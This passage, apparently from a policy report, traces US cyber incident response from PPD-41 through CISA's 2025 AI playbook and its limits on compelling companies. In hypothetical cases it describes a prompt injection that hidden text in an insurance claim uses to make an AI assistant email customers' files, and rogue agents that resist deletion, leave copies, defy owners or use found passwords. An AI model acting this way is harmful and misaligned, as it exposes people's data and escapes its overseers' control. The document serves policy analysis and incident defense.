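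The directive doesn't take away agencies' existing powers, either. An agency that could already order a company to stop doing something can still do so during a cyber incident, whether or not a Cyber UCG exists. The 2016 plan lists some laws that agencies might rely on, including the Defense Production Act and Section 706 of the Communications Act, which lets a president take over or close communications facilities in wartime and certain other emergencies. Under the plan, responders should involve regulators early, mainly because a repair may need a regulator's approval or a waiver.

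### The national plan and its unfinished revision

PPD-41 gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to produce a national plan. Secretary Jeh Johnson announced the plan's release "on-schedule" on January 18, 2017 (Intelligence Community News, *DHS Secretary Johnson releases statement on National Cyber Incident Response Plan*). President Trump took office two days later. CISA, created in 2018, inherited the plan.

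The document describes itself as a strategic framework. Despite its name, it doesn't give instructions for handling an incident, and it leaves the detailed plans to agencies, industries and companies. Its main addition is an account of the role of private companies.

Companies take part in a Cyber UCG voluntarily. The plan limits participation to organisations with significant responsibility, capability or authority for the particular incident, which should send people who can commit their company's resources. These representatives help set priorities and approve a shared action plan for the next stage of the response. The plan identifies the companies that run the foundations of the internet as often the best placed to help. A cloud provider hosting a runaway AI agent would be an obvious company to invite. If it sent someone with the authority to cut the agent off, the group might not need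 an order, but the plan offers no way to compel a provider that sent no one.

Likewise, Homeland Security's technicians generally need the victim's request or consent before helping on site. Some regulations and contracts impose stricter duties, such as mandatory reporting, and the plan leaves those in place.

The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy called for an update to the 2016 plan. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft for public comment, would start some of the arrangements at level 2 instead of level 3. It names CISA as the lead for asset response and adds the JCDC, which did not exist in 2016, to bring companies together. Agencies in the Cyber Response Group would rate incidents by consensus, and the National Security Council would decide if they disagreed. This is a clearer way to break a deadlock than the 2016 plan offers, though one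 more meeting might delay the rating.

The draft also accounts for a newer law, the Cyber Response and Recovery Act, which created a formal declaration that PPD-41 lacks. The Secretary of Homeland Security, working with the National Cyber Director at the White House, can declare a significant incident if the resources otherwise available are probably not enough. CISA then coordinates the asset response and can draw on a special fund. A declaration lapses after 120 days unless the Secretary renews it. The declaration does not let CISA order a company to shut anything down.

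The draft plan is still voluntary for everyone outside the federal government, and it still applies only to the cyber part of an incident. If a failed control system cuts off a city's water, other emergency arrangements cover help for residents.

Public comments on the draft plan closed on February 14, 2025. CISA's web page for the plan, *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*, still offered the draft after that date, and CISA does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. PPD-41 itself seems to remain in force. In November 2026 CISA issued new response guidance for its own staff, which does not replace the national plan. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*, reported that the guidance uses language borrowed from military and intelligence planning and covers what senior officials need to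 know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond.

### A bad update at sixty hospitals

Suppose a company in Tennessee sells software that hospitals use to look up patients' medications. At 2 a.m., the company sends out an update that is faulty but involves no attacker. By 4 a.m., nurses at sixty hospitals in five states cannot open their patients' medication lists. In the steps below, "advice only" marks each point where someone may recommend an action but cannot order it under PPD-41.

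1. At 4:10 a.m. a hospital in Georgia calls CISA. It could have called the FBI or HHS instead, and PPD-41 does not require it to call anyone. The CISA officer suggests disconnecting the updated machines and switching to paper. *Advice only: the hospital decides.*
2. CISA has to notify other relevant agencies quickly, so it calls the FBI and HHS. It also urges the software company to warn customers who have not installed the update yet. *Advice only: the government generally leaves that warning to the victim, although CISA could decide that the danger justifies a public statement.*
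3. At 6 a.m. the FBI still cannot rule out sabotage. Its agents ask the company to copy the failed servers before repairing them. *Advice only: the company can refuse unless the FBI gets a warrant or uses some other legal power.*
4. By 8 a.m. ambulances are bypassing emergency rooms in three cities. The federal cyber centers rate the incident at level 3, which makes it significant. The company argues for level 2. *Advice only, this time from the company: the government makes the rating.*
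5. HHS and the Department of Homeland Security request a Cyber UCG. Two agencies are enough, so they do not have to wait for the White House. The FBI, CISA, the intelligence director's office and HHS assign senior staff and invite the company to join them. *Advice only: the company may decline.*
6. At 10 a.m. the federal members agree that the company should withdraw the update everywhere. Its engineers worry that this would scramble medication orders entered since 2 a.m., and want until evening to write a repair. The group can offer experts or take the matter to the Cyber Response Group. *Advice only: neither group can order the company to withdraw the update.*
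7. The Department of Veterans Affairs runs some of the affected hospitals and wants to restart its systems. The White House budget office, the FBI and CISA send it a joint recommendation to wait. *Advice only: under PPD-41, Veterans Affairs decides when to restart.*
8. Hospitals begin moving patients across state lines, so the Cyber UCG joins up with the officials managing the medical emergency. A governor can send in the state's National Guard to help. That is a real order, but it comes from the governor's own powers and is addressed to the Guard, not the software company.

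The federal government would need some other law to force the company to withdraw the update at 10 a.m. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, can order recalls of dangerous medical devices, but much of the software that hospitals use for records does not legally count as a device. The company would probably cooperate anyway to keep its customers and avoid lawsuits, and the main disagreement would be over whether withdrawing the update was safe.

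That argument would be harder to have if the update had installed an AI agent that was rewriting the medication lists. The officials would make the same calls and reach the same limit, but the agent would keep changing records while they and the company debated what to do.

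## 2020 to 2024: the directive in real incidents, and where binding orders came from

The White House had publicly announced only four Cyber UCGs by January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025). Three dealt with the SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange and Salt Typhoon hacks, and one prepared for cyberattacks linked to Russia's war in Ukraine. There may have been others, because the White House does not have to disclose them. To force anyone to act during these years, officials had to use other powers.

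### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a software company, made Orion, a program that many federal agencies used to monitor and manage their networks. Hackers from Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service hid code in Orion's updates, so customers gave them access by installing what looked like routine updates. The hackers began breaking into SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. FireEye, a private security firm, uncovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network.

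On Sunday, December 13, CISA issued an emergency directive, *ED 21-01*, that required civilian agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions of Orion immediately, the only way it knew to stop the intruders. Agencies had to confirm by noon on Monday that they had done so.

The order also dealt with a conflict that PPD-41 does not resolve, between preserving evidence and removing the intruder. Agencies with staff who could copy a computer's memory had to do so before disconnecting, and the rest had to disconnect immediately.

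CISA then published conditions for switching Orion back on, in guidance dated January 6, 2021. An agency that had never run an infected version could use Orion if it met extra security requirements and installed a newer release, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had examined. If an infected copy had contacted the hackers but they had gone no further, the agency also had to investigate and report to CISA before restarting. If the hackers had gone further, the machines had to stay disconnected until the agency had consulted CISA. Maldonado complained that the government published no standard of this kind in the AI shutdown of June 2026.

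The directive covered civilian agencies and the systems that contractors ran for them, but not the military, the intelligence agencies or any company's own network. A bank running the same infected program faced the same danger, but CISA could not order it to disconnect anything. In a press release that Security Magazine carried, CISA's acting director could only "urge all our partners" in business and elsewhere to check their systems.

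According to CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise*, the three lead agencies under PPD-41 formed a Cyber UCG for the incident within days, with support from the NSA. The White House later estimated that about 18,000 customers had downloaded the infected update and that the hackers had then broken into nine federal agencies and about a hundred companies.

### Microsoft Exchange

In March 2021, while the SolarWinds investigation was still under way, Microsoft announced that hackers were exploiting flaws in Exchange, its email software for organisations that run their own mail servers. CISA issued another emergency directive the next day, but the agency could not give orders to the businesses, schools and local governments that owned most of the exposed servers. The White House later blamed hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security.

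Installing Microsoft's fix did not remove hackers who had already broken in. They had left web shells (small programs for controlling a machine remotely) on many servers, and these kept working after the update.

A second Cyber UCG took on the problem. Agencies told GAO that it involved private companies more fully than earlier groups had. In mid-March Microsoft released a one-click tool that small businesses with no technical staff could use to protect their servers. On April 19 officials stood down both groups. The White House's *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021) attributed this to a large increase in patching and a drop in victims.

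Coordination seems to have worked fairly well here, where a fix existed and most owners wanted it. It is harder to tell how much of the patching the group brought about, since owners were also hearing from Microsoft and reading about the hack in the news.

### What GAO found

The agencies GAO interviewed thought working with companies had made their response more efficient. They also said the groups had improved coordination by giving agencies and companies a central place to talk.

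Sharing information among the agencies was often slow and difficult, even though the president had instructed them to work together. Investigators also ran short of evidence because some agencies had kept much less data than others. If an agency deletes its network records after a month, investigators can't use them in December to trace what an intruder did in June.

GAO drew these lessons from interviews and the agencies' own after-action reports, so they are largely the responders' judgment of themselves, and the praise is less convincing than the complaints.

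### Colonial Pipeline shuts itself down

Less than three weeks after the White House stood down the two groups, Colonial Pipeline, which supplies nearly half of the East Coast's fuel, shut down its pipeline without asking anyone in government. Shortly before 5 a.m. on May 7, 2021, an employee had found a ransom note on a company computer. Criminals had locked part of the company's office network and wanted money to release it.

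A control room supervisor ordered the pipeline shut down to keep the attack from spreading to the computers that run it. Joseph Blount, the company's chief executive, told a Senate committee that June that workers began the shutdown at about 5:55 and had stopped all 5,500 miles by 6:10. The supervisor did not know whether the hackers had reached the pipeline's controls, and a federal official making the same decision at that hour would have known even less.

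Colonial called the FBI first, and the FBI brought in CISA. Brandon Wales, CISA's acting director, told senators four days after the attack that he did not think the company would have contacted his agency otherwise. CISA was then still waiting for technical details that it could have used to warn other companies.

The early call to the FBI did help Colonial. The company had paid the criminals 75 bitcoins, then worth about $4.4 million, and in June federal agents seized most of the bitcoins under a court warrant.

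The pipeline stayed shut for five days, and drivers in the Southeast emptied gas stations. The White House put the Energy Department in charge of the federal response. Officials used their legal powers mostly to relax rules, such as the limit on tanker drivers' working hours. The Congressional Research Service could not establish whether the government formed a Cyber UCG.

Colonial could shut down its pipeline so quickly because it controlled the whole system from one place, much as Anthropic controlled its models when it switched them off in June 2026.

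### Salt Typhoon

In October 2024, news outlets reported that hackers working for the Chinese government had broken into American telephone and internet companies. The group, known as Salt Typhoon, took call records and spied on the communications of senior officials and political figures. It may also have reached the systems that carriers use for court-approved wiretaps. The White House reportedly formed a Cyber UCG on October 8, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The UCG met daily to investigate and help the carriers respond, according to Axios' *At least 8 U.S. telcos compromised in Chinese hack, White House says* (2024).

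Sharing information produced at least one clear result. The government told carriers what techniques the hackers used and how to spot them, which led to the discovery of a ninth victim, according to The Record's *US adds 9th telecom company to list of known Salt Typhoon targets*.

After months of searching for suspicious activity, T-Mobile's security chief and three colleagues went to a data center in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026).

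Other carriers had serious security weaknesses. At one, a single administrator account had access to more than 100,000 routers, so hackers who took it over could move across the entire network. Anne Neuberger, the White House's deputy national security adviser for cyber, warned that investigators might never learn the full extent of the hack. The hackers had covered their tracks, and companies, like the agencies in the SolarWinds case, had not kept adequate records.

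Neuberger said that voluntary security practices were "inadequate" (Fortune, 2024). The Cyber UCG could not impose mandatory ones, so she publicly urged the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the independent agency that regulates carriers, to do so.

In January 2025, the FCC used a 1994 wiretapping law to issue a ruling that would have required carriers to secure their networks better and certify every year that they had a plan for managing cyber risk. The commission's new Republican majority reversed the ruling that November in a party-line vote (The Record, *FCC spikes Biden-era cyber regulations prompted by Salt Typhoon telecom breaches*, 2025). The FCC (2025) called the earlier ruling unlawful and ineffective, and pointed to improvements that carriers had made since the Salt Typhoon hack.

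Those improvements may not have been enough. Three weeks later, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, complained that intelligence agencies were giving him conflicting assessments of whether the hackers still had access. He believed they did, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government* (2025). Yet when Warner and Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced a telecom security bill in September 2026, they again chose voluntary standards, which a joint group from government and industry would write (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*).

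An independent investigation might have shown which side was right. In May 2021, President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members came from government and industry, to study major cyber incidents much as the National Transportation Safety Board studies plane crashes. It had no power to demand records or testimony. The board was supposed to convene whenever the government formed a Cyber UCG, but it never reviewed SolarWinds or the 2021 Exchange hack. It published three reports on other incidents, including one on the Log4Shell software flaw. It was reviewing Salt Typhoon in January 2025 when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members, and the review ended without a report.

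### Powers that could bind someone

Besides the FCC's short-lived ruling, the government used or created five powers in these years that could compel something or override an owner's wishes.

| Power | Legal basis | Whom it reaches | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA emergency directive | 44 U.S.C. § 3553(h) | Civilian federal agencies, including systems that contractors run for them | Ordering any lawful step to protect a system, including disconnecting it |
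| CISA subpoena | Section 1716 of the 2021 defense authorization act | Companies that can identify the owner of an exposed system, such as internet providers | Demanding the owner's name and contact details |
| FBI removal of malicious code | A judge's warrant under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure | Infected computers that the warrant describes, including private ones | Deleting the code without the owner's consent |
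| Pipeline security directive | 49 U.S.C. § 114(l)(2) | Pipeline companies that the transport regulator designates | Ordering reports and security measures |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 | Critical infrastructure companies, once the final rule takes effect | Demanding reports of incidents and ransom payments |

Congress created the emergency directive power in December 2015, in the same package as the 2015 Sharing Act. A directive requires a known or reasonably suspected threat that puts an agency's information security at substantial risk. If an AI agent began tampering with records at the Social Security Administration, CISA could probably order every civilian agency to disconnect the agent, but it could not order the developer to stop running it for anyone else.

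Agencies are legally bound to obey, but CISA has no real means of punishing one that doesn't. In December 2024 CISA issued a binding operational directive, the type it uses for less urgent matters, that gave agencies until June 2025 to adopt certain cloud security settings. In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general documented the consequences of this weak enforcement, finding that 88 of 102 agencies had missed the deadline and 78 still had not fully complied by February 2026 (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*).

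Those figures probably exaggerate the problem, because an agency that skipped one required setting counts the same as one that ignored them all. Officials may also take an emergency order more seriously. But directive authority includes the power to penalize refusal, and without that power CISA does not quite have directive authority even over the government's own computers.

### Subpoenas, warrants and pipeline rules

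CISA's subpoena power has the narrow purpose of identifying the owners of vulnerable systems so the agency can warn them. CISA scans the internet for systems with known weaknesses and might find an exposed control panel for a water pump. The scan shows the panel's internet address but not which town owns it, and privacy law generally stops the internet provider from voluntarily telling the government. Since January 2021, CISA has been able to subpoena the provider for the owner's identity. It must then warn the owner within seven days, but the owner can ignore the warning.

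This power would be of limited use for finding whoever is running a rogue AI agent. The law covers systems that relate to critical infrastructure and have a specific security weakness. A well-secured server in a rented data center would probably not qualify, however much damage the agent on it was doing elsewhere.

The FBI went further during the Exchange response by deleting the hackers' web shells from servers without asking the owners first. Many owners had removed the web shells themselves by April 2021, but hundreds of servers in the United States still had them. A federal judge in Texas gave the FBI a warrant to remove them, and agents sent a command through each web shell that made the server delete it. They did not fix the underlying flaws or look for other malicious programs. The FBI tried to notify the owners afterwards.

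Of the powers in use, this one comes closest to dealing with a runaway AI system whose owner cannot be found or no longer controls it. The FBI could in principle delete copies of an AI agent from machines the agent had broken into. But the FBI can get a warrant only if it suspects a crime, and the rule it relied on in 2021 applies to investigations of people who damage computers illegally. If nobody intended the agent to attack anything, it is much less clear that a judge could approve the operation. The agent might also resist deletion or have left undiscovered copies, whereas the web shells were passive.

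The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversees pipeline security as well as airport checkpoints. Congress gave it the power to issue orders in 2001, but it relied on voluntary guidelines for pipelines until the Colonial attack. Three weeks after the attack, TSA required the operators of about a hundred critical pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, later extended to 24. A second directive that July required specific protections against ransomware and a plan for recovering from an attack. TSA can issue such directives without the usual public comment period when it must act immediately to protect security, and it can fine companies that disobey. A board of senior officials has to approve any directive lasting more than 90 days.

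### A declaration that nobody has used

In November 2021 Congress passed the Cyber Response and Recovery Act as part of an infrastructure law. A declaration under the Act by the Secretary of Homeland Security mainly serves to release money. Congress provided $20 million a year for five years, which CISA can spend on hunting for intruders, analysing malicious code and helping public and private victims replace damaged equipment.

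The secretary must personally decide whether to make a declaration, and can make one before any harm occurs if an incident is about to happen. No secretary appears to have made one by early December 2026. A secret declaration is unlikely because the law requires the secretary to publish any declaration in the Federal Register within 72 hours.

Salt Typhoon did not lead to a declaration, and neither did the February 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which handles insurance claims for much of the American health system. One reason may be that a declaration can be made only if other available resources are likely to fall short. The fund is also small compared with the damage a major attack can do. Change Healthcare's owner put its own costs from the attack at more than $2 billion.

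### The 2022 reporting law

The SolarWinds and Colonial incidents convinced many in Congress that the government could not rely on victims to come forward. In March 2022, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. A company covered by the law must report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has happened, and any ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

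When CISA suspects that a company has failed to report, it can ask for the information. If the company doesn't answer within 72 hours, CISA can issue a subpoena, which the Justice Department can enforce in court. The law does not let CISA tell the company how to respond to the attack.

These duties don't apply until CISA finishes the rule that spells out who must report and what. It proposed a version in April 2024 that would have covered more than 300,000 organisations, and many commenters asked it to narrow the scope. CISA then missed the legal deadline of October 2025. It planned public meetings for March and April 2026 but postponed them when the Department of Homeland Security's funding lapsed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026). It held the meetings in June and now aims to finish the rule by September, according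 to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1. The review was still pending on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*), and CISA does not appear to have published the rule by early December. More than four and a half years after Congress passed the law, most companies still report to CISA only if they choose to, though some, such as pipeline companies under TSA's directives, must report.

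Even a finished rule might miss some AI failures. The law's definition of an incident covers harm to computers or data "without lawful authority", so a hospital whose AI agent deleted appointment records it had permission to delete would probably have nothing to report. Mascellino describes a new voluntary form that CISA released on November 9, on which organizations state whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. The hospital's case would not fit easily into those categories either.

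### Whether a coordinating body ever gave an order

The public record contains no binding order from a Cyber UCG. GAO, the government's auditor, did write in a later summary of its review that the SolarWinds and Exchange groups "issued directives and guidance to federal agencies". But the examples it gives are advisories, alerts and tools, none of which is binding, and it credits CISA separately with the emergency directives.

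The SolarWinds order cites the statute that authorises it and the law that delegates that power to CISA's director. CISA issued the order before the White House announced a Cyber UCG, so it did not need the group's permission.

Almost every binding act came from a separate statute. An exception was the FBI's removal of the web shells, which relied on a warrant that a judge issued under court rules. The warrant let agents remove the shells themselves instead of ordering the owners to do it.

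The coordinating bodies also had some influence over orders others issued. CISA was in the SolarWinds group while it revised its instructions to agencies, and it relied on the NSA's examination of Orion when it let agencies turn the software back on. Neuberger used her position to press the FCC for binding rules on carriers. But the FCC's commissioners had to vote for those rules, and a later majority could repeal them without consulting the White House officials who had wanted them.

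No official in these cases ordered a private company to disconnect its own system while an attack was under way. TSA probably could have ordered a pipeline company to do so, since it can impose security measures immediately and fine companies that refuse. No agency had a comparable emergency power written for software companies or AI developers.

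## 2021 to January 2025: the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative and its AI playbook

CISA could not order software companies to act, so it tried to get them to plan and work with it. On August 5, 2021, three months after Colonial shut down its pipeline, the agency launched the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), which brings government analysts together with companies' security engineers. In 2024 the group began testing a procedure for AI incidents, which CISA published in January 2025.

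### An office that writes plans

The collaborative's legal basis dates from January 2021, when Congress used the annual defense authorization act to set up a planning office inside CISA. The U.S. Code's *Joint cyber planning office* section makes the office responsible for writing plans for both agencies and companies to defend against cyber incidents and recover from them. The office's head must involve companies as far as practicable, run exercises, and support whoever carries out a plan. The FBI, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and several other federal bodies send representatives.

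The section does not let the office order a company to do anything. The office may draw on the powers of participating agencies, but those powers keep their usual limits, so the FBI still needs a warrant.

The office is supposed to help agencies create the agreements they need to carry out plans quickly once they have identified an incident. Such agreements could be useful in an AI emergency. A cloud provider, for example, might agree in advance to suspend a customer's AI agent within an hour of receiving certain evidence from CISA. The provider could refuse to sign, but if it signed, officials would not have to negotiate the terms during the emergency.

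### What members promise and receive

By May 2024 the JCDC had 321 partner organisations, with direct representation from 12 of the country's 16 critical infrastructure sectors, according to *Optimizing CISA’s Cyber Operational Collaboration Platform* (2024), a review by the outside advisers on the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee. Members include Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Verizon.

A company that wants to join the JCDC emails CISA. According to CISA's *JCDC FAQs*, members accept "a reciprocal expectation of collaboration", which means passing on tips, adding to what others have found and sharing what they see of hacking campaigns. The FAQs mention no penalty for a member that receives information but shares none. Members must send technical staff, such as threat analysts, and must respect the confidentiality labels on the information they receive. Joining does not help a company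 win federal contracts.

In return, members get access to government analysts and to each other, mostly through the messaging service Slack. Some channels serve one sector, and CISA opens others for a single problem. A few let members gather immediately in an emergency. Members also receive CISA's publications. The agency shared 254 of these with members and its foreign partners in 2023, according to CISA's *JCDC Success Stories*.

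The JCDC can bring together companies that would not meet in an ISAC. A bank that reports an attack to FS-ISAC reaches other financial firms, but the attacker may be renting servers from a cloud company and getting in through another company's software. In a JCDC channel, the bank, the cloud company and the software company could share what they know with each other and the FBI.

Most of the group's projects involve no more than 20 of its 321 organisations. CISA picks the subjects for its plans every year. Each plan has its own rules for who activates it, and CISA, another agency or a company may then carry it out. If none of the plans anticipated an AI emergency, the response would presumably start with a Slack message and a conference call.

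### Log4Shell

The JCDC's best-known case began in December 2021, four months after its launch, with a flaw called Log4Shell. The flaw was in Log4j, free code that records what a program does, which developers had built into an enormous range of products. An attacker could take over a machine by getting it to record a specially written line of text, sometimes just by typing the line into a website's login box.

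The volunteers who maintain Log4j released a fix quickly, though they soon had to release others. Finding the code was harder, because many organisations did not know which of their products contained it. A hospital might have had it in its billing software, phone system and door locks without having chosen to install it.

The JCDC was well suited to this problem, which was largely one of missing information. On December 11, Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, announced a group of senior leaders within the JCDC to coordinate the response and pool what members could see of the flaw and of attempts to exploit it. CISA also kept a public list of affected products that outsiders could add to. It ordered civilian agencies to fix their systems but only advised everyone else to do the same.

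The advisory committee later counted Log4Shell and the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine as the JCDC's main successes. This is fairly weak evidence of the JCDC's effectiveness, because CISA had commissioned the review, the committee relied on briefings, and its report has no figures for systems fixed or attacks prevented. Log4Shell was also a favourable case for a voluntary group. Software makers and their customers mostly wanted the same thing, and although the fix took time, they kept the products they depended on. A developer that CISA asked to withdraw its most profitable AI model would have much more to lose by cooperating.

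### What members complained about

Several unnamed participants told Politico in February 2024 that the JCDC was badly managed, acted slowly on their tips and had too few technical experts, according to The Record's *CISA advisors urge changes to JCDC's goals, operations, membership criteria*. These complaints may not be typical of the group's more than 300 members, but senior Republicans and Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee also asked CISA how the group worked. One called for "clarity, structure, and governance", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Key House lawmakers seek information on Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative operations* (2024).

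In June the advisory committee confirmed part of the criticism. It asked CISA to keep the JCDC focused on live incidents instead of policy debates, and to build a directory of members' skills so that staff would know whom to call. Nearly three years after the launch, companies still could not easily tell what qualified them for membership, and the committee asked CISA to set clear criteria within 60 days for joining the group, staying in it and using its information channels.

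Easterly (2024) accepted all three recommendations that October in *Formal Response to Recommendations Provided on June 5, 2024*. She pointed to new channels for urgent incidents and a monthly summary of the group's work. CISA was still studying the membership criteria and promised to finish within 60 days of her accepting the recommendation, by which time the committee's deadline had already passed.

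Clearer criteria would not necessarily make companies share information. Easterly told the committee that firms were used to dealing with the government through lobbyists and lawyers, and that CISA was asking them to send engineers to sit beside competitors. According to an opinion piece in CyberScoop about the AI playbook, many companies worried after the Colonial attack that sharing details with federal agencies would expose their data or get them into trouble with regulators. Clayton Romans, the JCDC's associate director, also had trouble getting resources from other parts of CISA and the rest of the government.

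### The loss of staff and contractors

The JCDC had a small federal staff and relied on contractors to write memos, arrange meetings and keep in touch with other agencies. In July 2025 its contract with ICF, a consulting firm, expired before the Department of Homeland Security renewed it. The number of ICF contractors fell from more than 100 to 10, people familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive. The secretary, Kristi Noem, had insisted that her office approve almost every contract in the department, and a one-year extension was awaiting that approval, reportedly along with more than a thousand similar requests.

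A CISA spokeswoman replied that the agency was cutting waste and taking steps to avoid any effect on its work. CISA would not say what the steps were.

The agency as a whole had also shrunk, losing about a third of its workforce, and was still rebuilding in June 2026 (Bhakta, 2026, *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*). One former senior official told Axios that with hundreds fewer people, "we are undoubtedly doing less" (*How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency*, 2026). The acting head, Madhu Gottumukkala, told Congress that CISA had helped more than 4,000 victims of cyber incidents in the past year and assessed over 30,000 incidents. These figures cover the agency's overall caseload, so they are little evidence of whether companies were still working with it through the JCDC.

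*CISA cyber partnerships face 'standstill' amid cuts* (Federal News Network, 2026) reported in April that CISA partnerships had stalled. CISA has since committed to deeper partnerships in its October strategic plan (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*), and a November internal memo from its acting chief made partnerships a priority (Geller, 2026, *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*). But CISA has lost the people who used to arrange the meetings, and the JCDC was probably weaker in late 2026 than when it wrote its AI playbook.

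### Two rehearsals for an AI incident

The JCDC held two tabletop exercises on AI in 2024. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an invented emergency without touching real systems.

The first exercise took place in June at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry spent four hours on a simulated cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. CISA called it the federal government's first exercise with private companies on responding to AI security incidents.

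CISA planned the second exercise for late September. AI companies and infrastructure operators that were already using AI tested a draft of the playbook. One of them, the networking company Cisco, wrote in *Advancing AI Security and Contributing to CISA’s JCDC AI Efforts* that the exercise had helped make the playbook practical. This is weak evidence, because Cisco had helped shape the playbook.

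CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists what the agency hoped to learn, such as how companies would handle an AI incident that unfolds in several stages and what they would need from the government. It says the lessons will go into the playbook but does not list them separately. The closest thing to a stated lesson is the playbook's advice to share information early and often, because the causes of security problems in AI systems are hard to identify. If a chatbot reveals one customer's records to another, its owner may need weeks to find out whether an attacker, a programming error or the model itself caused the leak. Other companies using the same chatbot would want to know about the leak before then.

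The exercises could test whether a procedure made sense, but not whether companies would follow it when they might be sued, because companies risk nothing by admitting to a simulated failure.

### The playbook, step by step

CISA released the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook on January 14, 2025, for companies that develop, supply or use AI. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the process and includes the reporting checklist.

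An insurance company, for instance, might use an AI assistant to read claims. Someone submits a claim containing hidden text that tells the assistant to email other customers' files to an outside address, and the assistant obeys. Under the playbook, the response would go roughly like this:

1. The insurer decides whether to tell the JCDC. The playbook encourages it to do so quickly, even if it is not yet sure what happened. The insurer can keep quiet unless some other law or contract requires a report.
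2. If it reports, it chooses how. It can email the JCDC or use CISA's encrypted web form, in which case a JCDC member should also alert the group by email. Companies that are not members can report too.
3. It fills in as much of the checklist as it likes. Many of the questions would suit any hack, such as when the attack happened and which internet addresses were involved. Others are specific to AI: the model's name and version, who developed it, which agent platforms were in use, and which outside systems the model could reach directly. The checklist also asks for the malicious prompt and the model's response to it.
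4. The insurer puts a Traffic Light Protocol label on the report and works out with CISA who else may see it.
5. CISA checks the report, compares it with others, removes identifying details and adds what it knows. It may invite other members to help, and they may decline.
6. CISA chooses what to do. It might notify other victims, circulate a way to detect the hidden text, publish a warning, or work with companies against the attacker's servers. It can advise the insurer to switch the assistant off and the supplier to repair it. Neither has to.

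According to the fact sheet, all actions under the playbook are voluntary. That seems to include the government's actions, since the fact sheet sets no deadline for CISA to answer a report or warn anyone. Members had complained a year earlier about slow responses to their tips, so even a target of a day or two would have been useful.

### Which protections apply

The playbook relies on the 2015 Sharing Act and cannot extend it. The insurer's malicious prompt should easily count as a cyber threat indicator, so the Act would protect it. The playbook also notes that a company keeps its legal privilege, such as the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice, when it shares information under the Act.

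Some of the checklist's other questions are less clearly safe to answer. Details of the model's architecture, or an estimate of the damage to the insurer's reputation, might not be necessary to describe the threat. A cautious lawyer would probably send the prompt immediately and hold back the rest for review. They would also want to check that an email to the JCDC uses the channel the Act requires for protection from lawsuits.

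The Act's future was also uncertain. In November 2026, associations of infrastructure operators were urging Congress to renew it for another ten years, citing AI threats as a reason to act quickly (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). If the Act lapsed again, companies would have less reason to follow the playbook's steps.

### Damage done with a valid login

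The playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident as something that, "without lawful authority", endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems it enables or creates, or of the information on any of them. PPD-41's definition of a cyber incident is similar but omits the condition about lawful authority.

The working definition for the first exercise, as SecurityWeek quotes it, also lacked the condition. It covered incidents serious enough to disrupt an AI system's behaviour and require someone to intervene, whatever the cause. CISA may have added the phrase to match the laws it works under, since the 2022 reporting law uses the same words. The phrase excluded many cases in which nobody breaks in.

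A trucking company might give an AI agent an administrator's login and tell it to delete the accounts of people who have left. The agent decides that anyone who has not logged in for a week has left, and deletes the accounts of 300 dispatchers who work from a shared screen. By morning the company cannot assign drivers to loads. Whether this is an incident depends on the definition and on how the agent came to delete the accounts:

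| How the agent came to delete the accounts | PPD-41 cyber incident? | Playbook AI cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's hidden text told it to | Yes | Yes |
| It misread its instructions and used its own login | Yes | Probably not |
| It ignored an order to leave dispatchers alone and used its own login | Yes | Unclear |
| It used a password it had found in an old file | Yes | Probably |

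The damage is the same in all four cases. The third case is unclear because "lawful authority" could mean what the agent's login allowed or what its owner wanted. The first meaning would exclude an agent that defied its owner for days but used only the access it had been given.

PPD-41 would cover all four, but federal officials would depend on reports from the companies, and the playbook includes no request to report the second case. The checklist would be an awkward fit anyway because it includes questions about the attacker's identity, methods and tools.

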